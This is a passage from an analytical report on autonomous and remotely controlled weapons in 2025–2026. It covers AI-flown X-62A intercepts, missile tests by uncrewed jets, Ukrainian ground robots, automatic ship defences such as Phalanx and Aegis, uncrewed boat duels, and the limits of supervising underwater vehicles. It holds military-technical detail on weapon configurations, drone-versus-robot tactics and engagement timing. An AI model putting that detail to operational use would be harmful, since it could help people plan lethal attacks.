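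The X-62A and similar experimental aircraft typically use simulated sensor data because real data are noisy and often incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In April 2026, testers used a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked the heat of a T-38, a crewed training jet, and the software used that data to steer the X-62A into 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Because the pod only receives heat, the X-62A could follow the T-38 without revealing itself by using radar.

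This was an advance on the 2020 trials because the software no longer had perfect information about the other aircraft. But the tests involved manoeuvring rather than weapons, and a safety pilot was again aboard. There were 27 completed intercepts, but calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts.

The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that a parallel series of tests that month covered safety rules meant to keep the software within operating limits set by its users. Such limits could matter as much as a supervisor's stop button in a fight that lasts only seconds, because they apply without anyone having to react.

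### Missile shots by uncrewed jets

Uncrewed aircraft carried air-to-air missiles long before software could fly a dogfight. The United States armed remotely controlled Predator drones with them in 2002, and one fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter before the fighter shot it down, according to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025). In a 2017 test, a larger American drone, the Reaper, destroyed a target drone. European Security & Defence (2025) cites that test in rejecting the Turkish manufacturer Baykar's claim that its Kizilelma was the first uncrewed aircraft to demonstrate air combat.

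The newer aircraft are jets that can do more of the flying themselves, and their missiles use radar to reach targets too far away to see. The US models belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters.

| Aircraft and date | Target | Source of target data | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey), November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Its own radar, according to Baykar | Unclear |
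| MQ-28 (Australia), December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | A crewed fighter | An operator on a crewed radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44A (United States), July 2026 | Simulated aircraft | Digital | A human operator |
| YFQ-42A (United States), November 2026 | Simulated aircraft | Digital | A human operator, under Air Force policy |

*Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that the Turkish test took place off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, on 29 November, though TWZ gives the date as 28 November. The testers launched a fast target drone in a prepared scenario. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) states that the Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked the target before the aircraft fired. Video from the target shows the missile hitting it almost head-on.

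The hit is well documented, but there is little documentation of how much the Kizilelma did by itself. Five crewed F-16s took part, and TWZ points out that they could have supplied the target's position. It was also unclear whether people in those jets, on the ground or both controlled the Kizilelma. Ten days earlier, the Kizilelma had locked its radar onto a crewed F-16 and simulated a shot, according to Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025).

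Baykar also demonstrated autonomous flying in December 2025, when two Kizilelma prototypes used the company's swarm software to fly in close formation, according to *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile* (Kabakcı, 2026). Holding formation is useful in a battle, but it doesn't involve choosing a target.

Much more is public about the Australian test. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired a live missile on 8 December 2025, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that the target was a Phoenix Jet, an uncrewed aircraft made for target practice, over the Woomera test range.

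Boeing (2025) describes how three aircraft divided the work. An operator on an E-7A, a crewed aircraft with a powerful radar, took charge of the MQ-28 after take-off. A crewed Super Hornet fighter identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position and fired after the E-7A's crew gave permission.

Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the Directive's definition it was semi-autonomous at most, because people identified the target and approved the attack. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have found and tracked the target alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*.

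The MQ-28A's AMRAAM missile shot took only four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. So few commands mean that the person did little of the flying, but one of them can still be the decision to attack. In a later Boeing bombing test, the MQ-28 flew itself to the release point but could not drop the bomb until its operator approved, according to New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*.

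The American tests used real missiles against simulated targets. In July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 missile at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The test could show that the aircraft released the missile safely and that its software handled the launch sequence, but not that the missile would hit an aircraft trying to escape.

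New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) attributes more of the work to the YFQ-44A, reporting that its software searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, while a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. Even if that is right, the target was a simulated aircraft, so the software did not have to pick a real one out of noisy sensor data, which the X-62A's software had done three months earlier.

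General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November with another shot at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. It launched its missile from an internal bay, which matters in combat because weapons under the wings reflect radar signals and make an aircraft easier to detect, as Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

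In all four tests the organisers arranged the target and the airspace in advance, and no enemy jammed the aircraft or shot at it. Such control is normal for a first weapon test, but it leaves out much of what makes air combat difficult. The tests also provide little evidence of how an uncrewed jet would choose a target among several aircraft when some are friendly.

American policy leaves the decision to fire with people for now. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. The general in charge of the programme nevertheless said that the tests supported the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. These statements are compatible if a person decides to fire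 and the software then carries out the launch.

Long-range missile combat may leave enough time for a person to approve each shot. Keeping a person in the loop becomes harder if the aircraft close to dogfighting distance or if many targets appear at once. Rogoway reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of the first generation of these jets by 2032. Under the present policy, a person would have to approve every missile they fire.

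## Fighting on land

Ground robots in Ukraine have attacked trenches, taken prisoners and reportedly held a position for weeks, nearly always under remote control. Their opponents were mostly soldiers. The machines that destroy ground robots are usually aerial drones, and there seems to be no well-documented fight between two armed ground robots.

### The record in Ukraine

Ukraine's December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, was the war's first documented all-robot assault, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall robot shield Ukraine's military evolution*. It involved dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching their camera feed. Ryan (2026) writes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that the UGVs kept watch, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ryan does not call the attack fully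 autonomous, because the UGVs needed human operators.

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers in the same region surrendered to robots. Ukrainian infantry had stormed their position twice and failed, with loss of life. The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP* reports that the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade then sent four remotely controlled UGVs, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* adds that an aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One UGV blew up the entrance to the bunker, and another drove up to it and stopped. The soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender, then walked to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade claims the attack was the first of its kind in history. There is video of the attack, but the claim is hard to corroborate, as Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina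 and Butenko point out in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*.

President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that uncrewed systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians holding it had surrendered. He didn't say which operation he meant. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* suggests an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025, in which the Khartiia brigade of the National Guard used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. But the 3rd Assault Brigade said two days after the announcement that the operation took place in summer 2025, and Deccan Herald also links the announcement to that attack. The 2025 surrender and the capture announced in 2026 are therefore probably the same event, though some accounts present them as two milestones.

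In late 2025, the Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, said that a single remotely controlled UGV with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Crews serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). The corps says no soldiers were at the position.

Surviving for 45 days would be unusual. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy detects and destroys them. Even a robot with a 95% chance of surviving each day would have a 10% chance of lasting 45 days. The corps may have been lucky, or it may have picked a well-hidden position that the Russians seldom attacked. If they seldom attacked, the robot's survival doesn't show that it can defend a position.

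The largest reported robot assault failed. Russian channels say that Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 UGVs against positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. One Ukrainian website dates the attack to 28 October 2026. By the Russian count, 18 vehicles carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and FPV drones and bomb-dropping drones stopped the attack. *28 robots for an assault?* (Defence24, 2026) gives the fullest account. It says that operators steer such robots through a low-mounted camera, often with a reconnaissance drone overhead, so both sides were almost certainly using remote control.

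All of this rests on Russian claims and video. Ukraine had not confirmed the action by 6 November, and it was unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part. Russian sources say the robots had no air cover, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*. If the list of weapons is right, it would explain the result quite well, because anti-tank and grenade launchers are poor weapons against small aircraft and the column could hardly defend itself after the drones had found it.

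Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the Russian drones' victory won't matter much, because Ukrainian industry is building tens of thousands of these machines and a later assault could succeed. But more robots of the same kind would face the same drones. The corps had better results when it combined robots with other forces. During Operation Vivaldi, its counter-offensive around Lyman from May to October 2026, UGVs fired grenade launchers at Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications. Heavy bomber drones also dropped UGVs more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026). Electronic warfare units reportedly disrupted over 20,000 Russian drone missions, which gave the robots some of the protection that the column of 28 seems to have lacked. The corps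 says it regained 277 square kilometres, but infantry fought there too, so that figure doesn't measure what the robots achieved.

Smaller attacks with machine-gun robots have gone well, at least in the cases that Ukraine has publicised. North of Dobropillya, operators of three aerial drones and two UGVs killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines, according to Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026). Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* reports that during an attack in the Zaporizhzhia region, Russian soldiers radioed that they were under machine-gun fire without realising that robots were shooting at them, and that all the UGVs returned to base.

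Much of this record comes from one source. The surrender and the 45-day position are both claims by the Third Army Corps or its 3rd Assault Brigade, and Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's robot company, NC13, speaks for both. The unit has real experience, and some of its operations are on video. But it chooses which ones to publish and probably favors successes, since the best-known failure became public through the Russians. Ukraine also has a reason to promote its robots because it wants to sell them abroad.

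### Have ground robots fought each other?

A BBC article of March 2026, reprinted by Graphic Online as *Armed robots take to the battlefield in Ukraine war*, quotes two Ukrainians who differ on whether ground robots are already fighting each other. "Robot wars are already happening," says Major Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands the unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) battalion of Ukraine's K2 brigade. Yuriy Poritsky, the head of the UGV manufacturer Devdroid, expects that a Ukrainian strike UGV will meet a Russian one "sooner or later". The article mentions talk of Ukrainian and Russian robots clashing with no people at the site, but gives no place, date or unit.

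The two men may not disagree much. Afanasiev's examples are robots that open fire where infantry would be afraid to go and robots that blow up enemy hideouts, so he may be using "robot war" for any fighting that robots do. Poritsky means a duel between armed ground vehicles. Poritsky's version fits the evidence better, and it is more credible because a manufacturer of armed robots would gain from saying that such a duel had already happened. In May, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, was still "counting down to a robot-against-robot engagement", as he put it in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026).

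Press reports add to the confusion by calling aerial drones robots too. The Wall Street Journal, as 404 Media quotes it, wrote "The robot wars began" about the moment in the Khartiia attack when Russian FPV drones started diving at Ukrainian ground vehicles. In Axe's headline about the Lyman assault, Russia answered "with robots of its own", which were also aerial drones. In both fights, people steered the machines on each side.

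Russia has armed UGVs. Its Kuryer can reportedly carry a heavy machine gun or a flamethrower, and its Lyagushka ("Frog") is packed with explosives. The Ukrainian news site Focus reported that Russian troops used tracked vehicles with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka as early as March 2024, but said it knew of no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of combat UGVs at once. A duel between UGVs is therefore possible, and one may already have happened unfilmed.

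### Why the opponent is usually a drone

Most ground robots on both sides carry supplies behind their own front line, where they never come within sight of the other side's supply robots. Even armed robots can only fight each other if they are on the same stretch of ground with no hill, wall or trees between them. Aerial drones can reach all of these robots. According to the BBC article, Ukraine's drones threaten anything that moves within 20 to 25 kilometres of the line of contact.

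Drones also have the advantage of speed. The Varkhan, a Ukrainian supply UGV, has a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots it and a crew 5 kilometres away launches an FPV drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour. The FPV drone arrives after three minutes. The UGV can drive at most one kilometre in that time, and the reconnaissance drone can follow it all the way. The attacker therefore has minutes rather than seconds to decide, which is one reason remote control works well enough for this kind of attack.

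Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its uncrewed-systems units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that the units recorded each hit on video and that specialists at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, checked the recordings. This is the best evidence that machines now routinely fight ground robots, with about 15 hit a day in October.

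The exact number is less certain. Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff counts only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. The ministry's count includes disabled robots, some of which Russia may have repaired and lost again, and the two bodies may apply different standards of proof. The ministry's count also excludes robots destroyed by artillery or mines, so it can't show what share of all losses drones caused.

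Ground robots are much harder to spot than trucks, and armour helps protect them from small bombs. Adevărul describes a UGV that drove 64 kilometres to evacuate a wounded Ukrainian soldier. Its armoured capsule protected him when a drone dropped a munition on it. UGVs can also shoot back. Ukraine's 28th Mechanised Brigade has unveiled a remotely controlled UGV with an Igla, a heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile, and soldiers expect future UGVs to serve as mobile turrets against drones, according to the Lowy Institute. An Igla suits helicopters and larger aircraft better than a cheap FPV drone, so the turrets, which are still mostly a forecast, would probably be more useful to a column like the one near Lyman.

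### Supply runs and combat missions

Ukraine's ground robots completed more than four times as many missions in October 2026 as in January. The Defence Ministry's monthly figures are from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* and, for October, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The table's last column gives the ministry's count of Russian robots hit, as Fraza reports it.

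| Month in 2026 | Missions by Ukrainian UGVs | Russian UGVs hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |
| September | – | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |

The two columns cover different armies, so dividing one by the other would not give a loss rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of Russian missions, which Ukraine cannot count.

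The "vast majority" of the Ukrainian missions are simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent. The ministry's monthly totals don't separate combat from other missions, but other figures suggest that assaults are a very small share. UNITED24 Media wrote in September that Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of assault missions with UGVs. NC13 alone claimed over 100 attacks by mid-April, perhaps because it counts every explosive robot sent against a shelter. Even if all those attacks had happened in March, they would have made up about 1% of that month's missions.

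Deccan Herald reports a much larger number of combat missions, saying Ukraine carried out more than 9,000 in March with UGVs equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the ministry counted 9,072 missions of all kinds that month.

Counts of supply runs also conflict. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives nearly 168,000 UGV logistics missions between March and 1 October, based on reports that operators file in the Delta battle-management system. The monthly table adds up to about 96,000 missions of every kind from March to August, and September could hardly have added another 72,000. The most likely explanation is that the larger number counts all reports that operators submitted, while the monthly series counts only successful missions that earned a unit points. Units can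 spend these points on equipment, which gives them a reason to log every run, so some of the growth since January may reflect better record-keeping.

Robots used for supply and evacuation seem to survive much longer than the 24 hours typical of UGVs in general. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two UGVs in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error. That is about 30 missions per vehicle lost, though two losses in one company are too few for a reliable average. The losses also date from 2025, before Ukraine's use of ground robots grew so quickly.

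### Getting across the ground

A ground robot has to get past obstacles that an aircraft can fly over. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that most UGVs use wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to repair. But they severely limit where a vehicle can go. A soldier can climb, jump and wade with a full load, and many enemy strongpoints can only be reached on foot.

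Trenches are particularly difficult for ground robots because armies dig them for people. A Ukrainian charity director quoted in Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* expects future trenches to be wider, smoother and better covered so that UGVs can move through them. Such trenches would help the defender's robots, but an attacker can't rebuild the enemy's trenches beforehand. Maksym Vasylchenko, director of the UGV manufacturer Tencore, believes humanoid robots will eventually fight. They might solve the problem, but none appears in the combat record.

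Small driving errors can also end a mission. A robot that tips over in a shell crater or loses a track stays there until someone pulls it free. Sending soldiers to do this exposes them to the danger the robot was meant to keep them out of, and sending another robot risks losing both. Units may therefore do best to abandon a cheap robot, or blow it up if it carries explosives. The operator has to avoid these errors while watching through a camera close to the ground, where tall grass can block the view.

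Driving on a battlefield is hard to automate. RAND compares the task with that of self-driving taxis, which still have trouble on city streets despite lane markings and traffic rules. A battlefield has neither, and shelling can change the ground overnight. The software also needs a lot of computing power. Onboard computers make each robot more expensive, while remote ones depend on a link that jamming and terrain can interrupt.

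RAND finds that autonomy on ground robots is so far mostly limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software has identified. But a Ukrainian tank officer with the callsign Afghan says in the BBC article that modern UGVs can move by themselves and detect the enemy. Both can be right if the robots drive themselves only over easy stretches. Devdroid was still working on a system to bring its robots back after a lost connection, which suggests that dependable self-driving was not yet common in March 2026.

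Technical limits are only part of the reason people still fire the weapons. Afghan says that the operator must make the final decision because a robot could attack a civilian or the wrong person, and that many limits on autonomy are self-imposed for ethical and legal reasons. Zinkevych doubts that software could reliably tell friend from foe. These objections are strongest when the targets are people, but Zinkevych's also applies to machines, since Ukrainian units already have trouble recognising their own drones.

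*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Army tried out autonomous robots at Fort Knox that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. DARPA has tested four ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. These tests are closer than the fighting in Ukraine to a supervised machine battle in their degree of autonomy. But simulated threats don't expose the robots to real attacks, such as those from FPV drones, which have been the main danger to UGVs in Ukraine.

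### Holding ground without infantry

Commanders and outside analysts disagree most about whether robots can hold the ground they take. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, calls the gradual replacement of infantry with UGVs the next "revolution" in warfare, according to Mint. His corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026. He says infantry now performs about a tenth of the tasks it did before drones came to dominate the battlefield.

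RAND expects ground robots to have their greatest impact in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. Tollast told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them with tanks that fight without infantry. A tank can destroy a position and block a road, but its crew can't easily search a cellar or notice someone crawling past in a ditch. A robot with one gun and one camera has the same weakness, and Russian soldiers near Lyman have advanced by slipping through Ukrainian lines alone or in pairs.

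The 45-day position is the best evidence against the analysts' view. It suggests that one armed robot can deny the enemy a small piece of ground if it gets ammunition and power every other day, either from people who come to it or by driving back. It doesn't show that robots could hold a whole section of the front, where many machines would need resupply at once and Russian drones would be watching the routes. When uncrewed systems clear a trench, soldiers must still move in to hold it or at least to change the batteries, Deccan Herald reports. Zinkevych said that after one of his unit's operations, an infantry group entered and took control of the position without firing a shot, according to Lucorg's *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*.

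Replacing a third of the troops is also less ambitious than it sounds. Infantry work near the front was mostly carrying, digging, watching and evacuating, and robots already do much of the carrying and evacuating. A corps could reach Biletskyi's target mainly by taking soldiers off supply routes, while the other two-thirds kept holding the line. Afanasiev, who is confident that robot wars have begun, agrees that infantry cannot be replaced and wants UGVs to support it.

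## Fighting at sea and under water

Ship defences are the oldest weapons that attack machines without a person approving each target. The US Navy has used one, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, since 1980. Its supervisors are aboard the ship it protects, so they need no radio link to stop it. The uncrewed boats now fighting each other in the Black Sea are newer but less autonomous, because people steer them and fire their guns remotely. Under water, people can seldom supervise a machine continuously.

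### Ship defences that fire by themselves

According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx automatically searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it destroyed them. Its original targets were anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft. The current version, Block 1B, adds an optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. Automatic fire is riskier against boats than against missiles, because many civilian boats pass close to warships, while hardly anything harmless flies at a ship at missile speed.

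A crew can choose how much such a system does on its own. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes this choice in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and weapons. The system combines data from several radars, a receiver that picks up enemy radio emissions, and coded friend-or-foe replies into a single track for each target, then ranks the threats. In one setting, it recommends an attack and the operators decide whether to carry it out. In automatic mode, it fires weapons, jams the threat, launches a decoy or combines these responses.

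Crews can also set conditions in advance. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' combat-system manuals, calls these settings "doctrine" and requires manuals to explain how to use them to select automated reactions. A crew might, for example, permit automatic fire only at objects that approach from one direction, fly low and fast, and do not identify themselves as friendly. The specification also distinguishes automatic from semi-automatic air defence.

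Aegis is the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can track more than 100 targets while guiding missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says Aegis' automation minimises its dependence on operators.

The crew can stop an automatic system by taking it out of automatic mode or ordering it to hold fire, but the time they have to do so varies greatly. If a missile skims the waves at 300 metres per second, a radar 20 metres above the water could first detect it about 28 kilometres away, a minute and a half before impact. Phalanx reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to notice a mistake and react would barely affect that engagement, so the crew controls Phalanx mainly by deciding whether to switch it to automatic.

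### Uncrewed boats against crewed targets

Ukraine's first uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) were boats full of explosives that operators steered into ships by remote control. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims that uncrewed vessels have destroyed or critically damaged more than 25 Russian military vessels. Russia has copied the method, and in August 2025 one of its USVs hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol, as described in The War Zone's *Russia Just Made Its First Successful Drone Boat Attack*.

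There is better evidence for the sinking of the Russian corvette Merkury at Benghazi, Libya, on 22 November 2026 than for most such claims. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine used seven USVs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No safe routes'*. Satellite images in Altman and Rogoway's *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026) show the ship capsized at its dock. The article also cites an Associated Press report, based on an initial investigation, that the defenders destroyed at least four USVs and that two hit the corvette. Ukraine says the attack also struck a cargo ship, which could account for the seventh USV.

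Ukraine has also launched missiles and drones from USVs. On 31 December 2024 a Magura V5 shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter with a heat-seeking missile, according to The EurAsian Times' *"Uno Reverse" Moment For Russia!*. Naval News' *World First* reports that a USV shot down a Russian Su-30 fighter near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. Heat-seeking missiles suit a rocking boat because they don't need precise aim before launch and steer themselves after it. In March 2025 USVs also carried FPV drones close enough to attack Russian air defences.

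Guns came later. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unleashes machine gun-toting drones into the Black Sea* (2026) describes an April 2026 attack on the Sivash drilling rig in which a machine gun fired from a floating platform, most likely a Sargan-3000 USV according to a Ukrainian military blogger. Russian special forces were on the rig, so this was another attack on people, but the same gun could also be fired at an uncrewed boat.

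### Uncrewed systems against each other

Aerial drones attacked USVs before USVs attacked each other. A Russian FPV drone hit a Magura V5 that was heading to Crimea, in what Defense Mirror's *Russian FPV Drone Downs Ukrainian Magura V5 USV in Black Sea Encounter* calls the first documented attack of this kind. Russian forces later released footage of what appeared to be a larger uncrewed aircraft destroying a Ukrainian USV with a missile, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Drone Aircraft Destroys Ukrainian Drone Boat*.

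Ukraine reported several fights between uncrewed systems at sea in 2026:

| Reported | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| June | Aerial drone, possibly a Bayraktar TB2 | Boats believed to be Russian USVs |
| 12 September | Sargan-3000 with a machine gun | Russian explosive USV |
| October | Sargan-3000 with a gun turret and an interceptor drone | Shahed attack drones |
| 16 November | Sargan-3000 with a gun turret | Russian USV |

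The September fight is the first known combat between two USVs. Ukrainian military intelligence detected the Russian boat, and the Navy sent a Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'First-ever battle'*. The Ukrainian operator fired short bursts that hit the Russian boat's hull, mast and antennas until it sank stern-first, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle*. The antenna damage could have mattered as much as the holes in the hull, since a remotely controlled boat is useless once its operator loses contact.

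The Kyiv Independent could not verify the Navy's account, but Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, identified the target as a Zafir, a small Russian boat built for explosive attacks. The video and this identification make the event credible, although both rely on footage that Ukraine selected. The fight was uneven because the Russian boat seemed to have no gun. A fight between two armed USVs would better show which side has the better boats and operators.

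The November fight took place in the dark and difficult conditions, according to Ракурс's *Український надводний дрон Sargan 3000 знищив російський МБеК*. LB.ua's *Український морський дрон Sargan 3000 знищив російський безекіпажний катер (видео)* (2026) reports that the Sargan chased the Russian boat, disabled it with gunfire and then destroyed it. By Ukraine's count, its USVs lead Russia's by two victories to none. Russia's defence ministry claimed on 13 November that two Ukrainian USVs had been destroyed within a week, according to RIA Novosti Crimea, whose report doesn't name the weapon used.

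Reports of these fights make the boats sound more autonomous than they were. One headline for Udinmwen's *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon* (2026) called both boats in the September fight "autonomous". The Ukrainian Navy credits the November victory to an "automatic turret". But Adevărul's *Dronele navale ale Ucrainei au ajuns să se confrunte direct* explains that the term covers any turret an operator can aim and fire without physically handling the gun, which would include a remotely controlled turret.

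Remote control works well enough against explosive USVs, as it does against ground robots, because the targets are slow. A USV travelling at 40 knots (74 kilometres per hour) takes about four minutes to cover 5 kilometres, so the operator has time to study it and adjust their aim after a miss, provided the link holds.

The Maritime Executive suggests that flotillas of small gunboats could hunt incoming explosive USVs. This is a forecast, but the need is clear because both sides have struggled to stop such boats. Russia may also deploy more of them. The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea* reports that in January 2026 the British Ministry of Defence assessed that Russia was trying to catch up with Ukraine in USVs and in defences against them.

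### Distance, civilians and capture

A camera on a small boat can't see far because it sits close to the water. At a height of 2 metres, its horizon is about 5 kilometres away, and it could see another boat standing 1 metre high at up to 8.6 kilometres in perfect conditions. Waves and haze shorten that distance. From an aircraft at 1,000 metres, the horizon is more than 110 kilometres away.

The horizon also limits direct radio links, so both sides control their boats through aircraft or satellites. Russian USVs work with Geran attack drones, which use cameras to help with navigation and radios to relay signals, according to Sutton. The Sargan-3000 uses the Starlink satellite network, Ракурс reports. A USV that seems to be fighting alone may therefore depend on an aircraft or satellite for images, communication or both.

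Voyages can be long. The Sargan-3000 has a stated combat radius of up to 1,600 kilometres, which would take nearly 22 hours to cover at 40 knots. Supervisors can work in shifts, but each new one has to learn what the boat has already encountered. A larger vessel can shorten the trip by carrying the boats part of the way. UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea* cites Ukraine's security service, the SBU, as saying that a "mothership" carried boats to their launch area for the attack on Benghazi. The Associated Press instead reported a launch from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya.

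The open sea also has few landmarks for a boat's software to compare with a stored map, as an aerial drone's software can do with roads and rivers. If a boat loses satellite navigation and its heading is wrong by one degree, it will be about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, even without currents. That error could put it in a shipping lane or make it miss a harbour entrance.

Mistakes are more dangerous when civilian ships are nearby. In October 2025 the Ukrainian Navy destroyed a Russian USV near important civilian shipping routes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Navy destroys Russian naval drone for the first time*. A hostile boat may also have people aboard. In the infrared video from June 2026, one target has two outlines that could be sensor masts or people, and nobody has verified that the boats were uncrewed (The Aviationist, 2026). An order to attack only uncrewed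 boats would have been hard for either a person or software to follow from that video.

Machines at sea are also easy to capture. A disabled boat can float until someone tows it away, whereas a disabled aerial drone usually crashes. In 2022 Iran's forces seized several small American uncrewed boats, which had nobody aboard to resist, and returned them after US warships intervened. In 2016 China took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea and later handed it back. A captor could copy a machine's software or learn how it recognises targets, so its owner may want it to sink itself or erase its data. If it instead shot at the sailors trying to board it, it would be attacking people rather than other machines.

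### Why underwater vehicles are hard to supervise

Radio hardly penetrates seawater because salt makes it conduct electricity. A radio wave falls to 37% of its strength over the distance

δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

where f is the frequency, μ the water's magnetic permeability and σ its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in seawater. At 1 megahertz, δ is only 25 centimetres, so almost nothing remains 10 metres down. At 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres, and about 2% of the wave's strength remains at that depth. Such low frequencies carry little data and need very large transmitting antennas. A submerged vehicle might receive a short order this way, but it could not send back a picture.

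Sound travels much further under water than radio waves do, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. An acoustic link carrying 5 kilobits per second over 5 kilometres would take 160 seconds to send a 100-kilobyte image, and even poor-quality video would need perhaps a hundred times that capacity. Echoes from the surface and the seabed can garble the signal, and an enemy can use any transmission to locate the vehicle.

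Some supervision is possible even over a slow data link. Two underwater vehicles approaching each other at 3 knots each take more than five minutes to close one kilometre. Over the same acoustic link, a short message that the software had found "an enemy vehicle, 80% certain" would reach the supervisor in just over three seconds, and an order to stop would take as long to reach the vehicle. The supervisor could therefore intervene in time, but would usually have to rely on the software's description of the target.

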